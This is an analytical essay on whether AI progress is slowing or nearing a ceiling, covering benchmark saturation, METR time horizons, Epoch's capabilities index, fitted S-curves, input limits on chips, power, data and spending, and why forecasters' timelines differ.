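A test can't show whether progress is slowing once scores are close to the maximum. The score's rise slowed from 13 points in seven weeks to 10 points in twelve weeks, but the odds doubled about every five weeks in both periods. That doesn't prove that progress was steady, because one problem can change the odds a lot near the top of the scale. If Astra had missed one more problem, its odds would have been about 20 to 1, and the second doubling time would have been eight weeks.

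Testers usually respond by making the test harder, which can create a false trend of its own. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of several tests, with 64.9 points. By early September the company behind the index had revised it, and the best score on the new version was 53. Plotting both scores on one graph would make AI appear to be getting worse.

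### Tasks that take a person a week

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the task length, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the system is expected to succeed half the time. To find it, METR gives a system many tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its success rate, and reads off the length at which the curve falls to 50%.

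The horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. It reached 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, given its range of uncertainty (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left little evidence of where it would start to fail. Lee therefore thought that an apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

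Most of the tasks used to estimate the original time horizons had taken people 8 hours or less, according to METR's progress report of February 2026. In May the newsletter post *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours, above which METR considered measurements unreliable. Estimating a ceiling from early data poses a similar difficulty.

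The choice of tasks also affects how fast the horizon seems to grow. In January 2026 METR changed its set of tasks, which lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, so the estimated growth in a year rose from tenfold to 17-fold, although the AI systems hadn't changed.

In November 2026, METR published another update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. So the series that had become unreadable in May was still rising when METR measured it with harder tasks.

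The update also included tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are a good reason not to treat the time horizon as a measure of all intellectual work. But one round of results can't show whether performance is flat or rising, so they aren't evidence of a limit.

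### Do the tests resemble real work?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's time horizon provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. A computer can score all the tasks, none involve cooperating or competing with others, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin also thinks METR timed too few people and chose the wrong ones.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares test results with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on real work. At 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%, AI can do tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for impossible tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating from test scores gives task lengths 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

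If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would trail the tests by about 18 months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings at one every 3.6 months. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. In that case, growth in real work would be slower as well as delayed.

But the evidence for a widening gap covers only a few months, and researchers choose which tasks to give AI. As systems improve, researchers may give them trickier tasks that take just as long, which would hold down the success rate. Naam's figures are much better evidence that the tests exaggerate what AI can do at work than that its progress there is nearing a ceiling.

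### An index with no top score

Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index because individual tests kept saturating. The index avoids the 100% ceiling by combining results from over three dozen tests. The table shows leading systems from Epoch AI's data, plus Epoch's September 2026 value for GPT-6 Astra.

| System | Release | Index | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
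| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 14.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 19 |

The last rate covers only three months, and the score for Claude Fable 5 is uncertain by about three points either way, so that rate doesn't show that progress has sped up again. But there is no sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change came around the time companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

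A steady rise on this index may correspond to exponential growth on another scale. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that each five-point gain doubles the length of the tasks an AI system can complete with 80% success. At 14 points a year, that length would grow about sevenfold every year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. One straight line for reasoning models and another for all other models described the data best, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study could not determine a growth rate.

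None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so this comparison couldn't have found one. The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on such tasks. The other three measures mostly test mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers. Progress may have been slower in other areas.

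METR looked for limits more directly in its study of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks. But METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. The blogger Zvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks, the part of the study most relevant to limits.

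### Fitting several S-curves to AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, did find a ceiling. They counted well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and modelled the running total as three waves, each following its own logistic curve:

$$L(t) = a_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{a_i}{1+e^{-(t-m_i)/w_i}}$$

Here $a_0$ is the starting level, $a_i$ is the ceiling of wave $i$, $m_i$ is its midpoint, and $w_i$ sets how long it lasts. They concluded that the current wave, based on deep learning, was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade between 2035 and 2040 unless someone made a fundamental breakthrough. A singularity therefore seemed unlikely in the foreseeable future.

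They also fitted separate curves to systems from universities, companies and collaborations between the two, and a single logistic curve to the number of AI papers in an online archive. The last column of the table, calculated from their fitted values, shows how much of the current wave had happened by 2023, when the data end.

| Series | Ceiling of current wave | Midpoint | Share complete in 2023 |
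|---|---|---|---|
| All AI systems | 1,665 | 2024.5 | 42% |
| Universities | 310 | 2017.6 | 73% |
| Companies | 597 | 2022.8 | 52% |
| Collaborations | 285 | 2021.7 | 60% |
| AI papers | 388,933 | 2024.9 | 35% |

The data for all systems and for papers stop before the fitted midpoint, and data from before the midpoint can hardly distinguish one ceiling from another. Counting all three waves, the fitted curve stands at 771 systems in 2023 and levels off at about 1,740, a little over twice as many. Sandberg and colleagues found that this ratio is typical of early estimates.

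The separate curves for each group show how uncertain the result is. In 2023 they add up to 768 systems, almost exactly the number on the curve for the total, so they seem to describe the same systems. But adding the groups together after fitting instead of before lowers the ceiling by nearly 500 systems, to about 1,255, and moves the peak in growth two years earlier, to 2022.

The published error bands don't reflect this uncertainty, because Jin and colleagues calculated them with a formula for straight lines. For the total in 2040, that formula gives a margin of only about three systems either way.

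They chose the three-wave model because it fitted the data better than four alternatives, including a simple exponential. The closest alternative was the log-periodic power law, in which growth accelerates towards a critical date. Analysts use this curve to describe financial bubbles. Its $R^2$ was 0.9995, compared with 0.9996 for the three waves, a difference too small to justify preferring a model with a ceiling.

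Even if the ceiling were right, it would apply only to the current wave. The model allows any number of later waves and doesn't predict when the next will start. Jin and colleagues expect new breakthroughs before this wave runs out. The number of well-known systems is also a poor proxy for what AI can do, since a machine that could do all of AI research alone would add only one to the count.

### Limits on chips, electricity and data

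Limits on inputs are easier to defend than ceilings fitted to trends, because people can count factories, power stations and dollars. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch estimated that by 2030 companies could train an AI system with about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> calculations, around 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Electricity was the tightest of the four constraints Epoch considered, followed by the supply of chips. In Epoch's September 2026 ranking, the largest operating AI data centre uses about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

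These limits apply only to particular dates, since a power station that isn't ready for a training run in 2030 may be ready for one in 2033.

A different limit is the supply of training data. Villalobos and colleagues, whose work Jin and colleagues cite, projected in 2024 that AI developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. People will keep writing, but not fast enough to keep up with training sets that grow several-fold each year. Developers have partly got around this limit by having AI systems practise on problems with checkable answers, which produces new training data. This works best in mathematics and programming, and could help explain why AI has improved so quickly there.

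### A spending trend that must bend

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on AI data centres. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) that this was 77% more than the year before. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If spending kept growing at 77%, it would reach that level after

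$$\frac{\ln(120{,}000/725)}{\ln 1.77} \approx 9 \text{ years}$$

| Year | Spending at 77% growth | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | Current plans |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | The four companies' revenue in 2025 was about $1.6 trillion |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 6% of today's world output |
| 2033 | $39 trillion | More than today's American economy |
| 2035 | $124 trillion | More than today's world output |

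Four companies can't spend everything the world produces, so growth in their spending must slow before 2035. Even if world output grows by 5% a year, that date moves back by less than a year.

The trend will probably slow much earlier. If it continued, the companies would be spending more by 2028 than their total revenue in 2025, so they would need much higher revenue or enormous loans. This earlier limit is less certain than the one in 2035, because nobody knows how much AI will earn or how long investors will wait for a return.

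An economic limit can also apply to one task at a time. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and human workers achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six AI systems in the NanoGPT contest. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, so $10,000 would pay for about 4%. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% with budgets of up to $10,000. Newer systems could well do better.

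Prices are less informative, because they partly reflect what customers will pay. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that running the Artificial Analysis tests on Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940, twice as much as on Claude Opus 4.8, for a score only 5.7% higher. This is weak evidence of steeply falling returns, because Anthropic had doubled its price per word. The 5.7% also comes from an average of many tests, which can hide large gains on some of them.

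### What happens to AI when spending levels off

The spending limit doesn't show what AI will be able to do in 2035. Money buys chips, but each dollar buys more computing power over time, and better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. Suppose that computing power per dollar grows by 40% a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues used. If spending on training also grows by 77%, the effective size of the largest training run grows by a factor of

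$$1.77 \times 1.4 \times 3 \approx 7.4$$

every year. If spending then stops growing, the factor falls to 1.4 × 3, or 4.2. Measured in doublings per year, progress slows by 28%. Spending has reached a ceiling in this example, but effective computing power is still more than quadrupling each year.

The real slowdown could be larger, because testing new algorithms also takes computing power. It could also be smaller if AI systems take over more of the research, and the spending figures aren't enough to tell which.

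### Why forecasters disagree

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum (2026). One of his reasons concerns reinforcement learning, in which an AI system practises tasks and gets a reward for success. Companies could increase this training very cheaply at first because it was such a small part of the total cost. If it accounts for 1% of the cost of training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once it accounts for half, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Further gains from scaling up reinforcement learning should therefore get much more expensive.

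The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, expects faster progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. Naam says the group's recent updates still project a singularity fairly soon. Zvi, who holds a similar view, writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI systems that can develop their own successors less than a year away.

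The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts is much more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median estimate of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050. Together these figures imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. The definition is demanding because it requires AI to be better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

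Forecasters who disagree about where AI stands today or how fast it will improve can arrive at very different dates, even if none of them assumes a ceiling. The table shows when AI would be able to complete a task that takes a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. The slower pace is only an illustration.

| Level in autumn 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's tests, 50% success) | 2028 | 2032 |
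| 16 minutes (work at OpenAI, 80% success) | 2030 | 2039 |

AI would be able to finish a year-long project in 2028 if METR's tests are right and the trend continues, or in 2039 if Naam's figures are right and progress slows markedly. Even the later date is well before 2050, though finishing a year-long project is less demanding than outperforming most professionals in every desk job.

Ord and the AI Futures Project make different assumptions about whether something else will make up for slower growth in inputs. If progress comes mainly from spending more, it should slow when spending does. If AI speeds up research enough before then, progress could continue or even accelerate. For the institute's panel, much also depends on whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to work that requires judgment. None of these positions depends on AI hitting a ceiling below human ability, and the panel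 evidently doesn't expect one, since it gives an 80% chance of general AI this century.

### Using an input limit to bound a date

A forecaster who wants to rule out an outcome by 2030 has to estimate how much it requires and put an upper bound on every input that could contribute. Suppose that a certain kind of AI would need a training run with 1,000 times the effective computing power of today's largest, and that spending on a single run can grow at most tenfold by 2030, about what four more years of 77% annual growth would give. Chips that improve by 40% a year would multiply that by 3.8, for a total increase of 38 times.

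Without better algorithms, this AI couldn't arrive by 2030. But if algorithms triple in efficiency each year, they contribute a factor of 81, which brings the total to about 3,100, more than enough. To rule out 2030, the forecaster would need not only the limit on spending but also good evidence that algorithms will improve by less than a factor of 2.3 a year.

If the AI needed a million times today's effective computing power, "not by 2030" would be a much safer claim. Algorithms would have to improve nearly 13-fold every year to make up the difference by 2030, faster than any rate mentioned so far. But even if spending stayed flat from 2030, effective computing power would reach a million times today's level in about 2034 if the other two factors kept growing as before.
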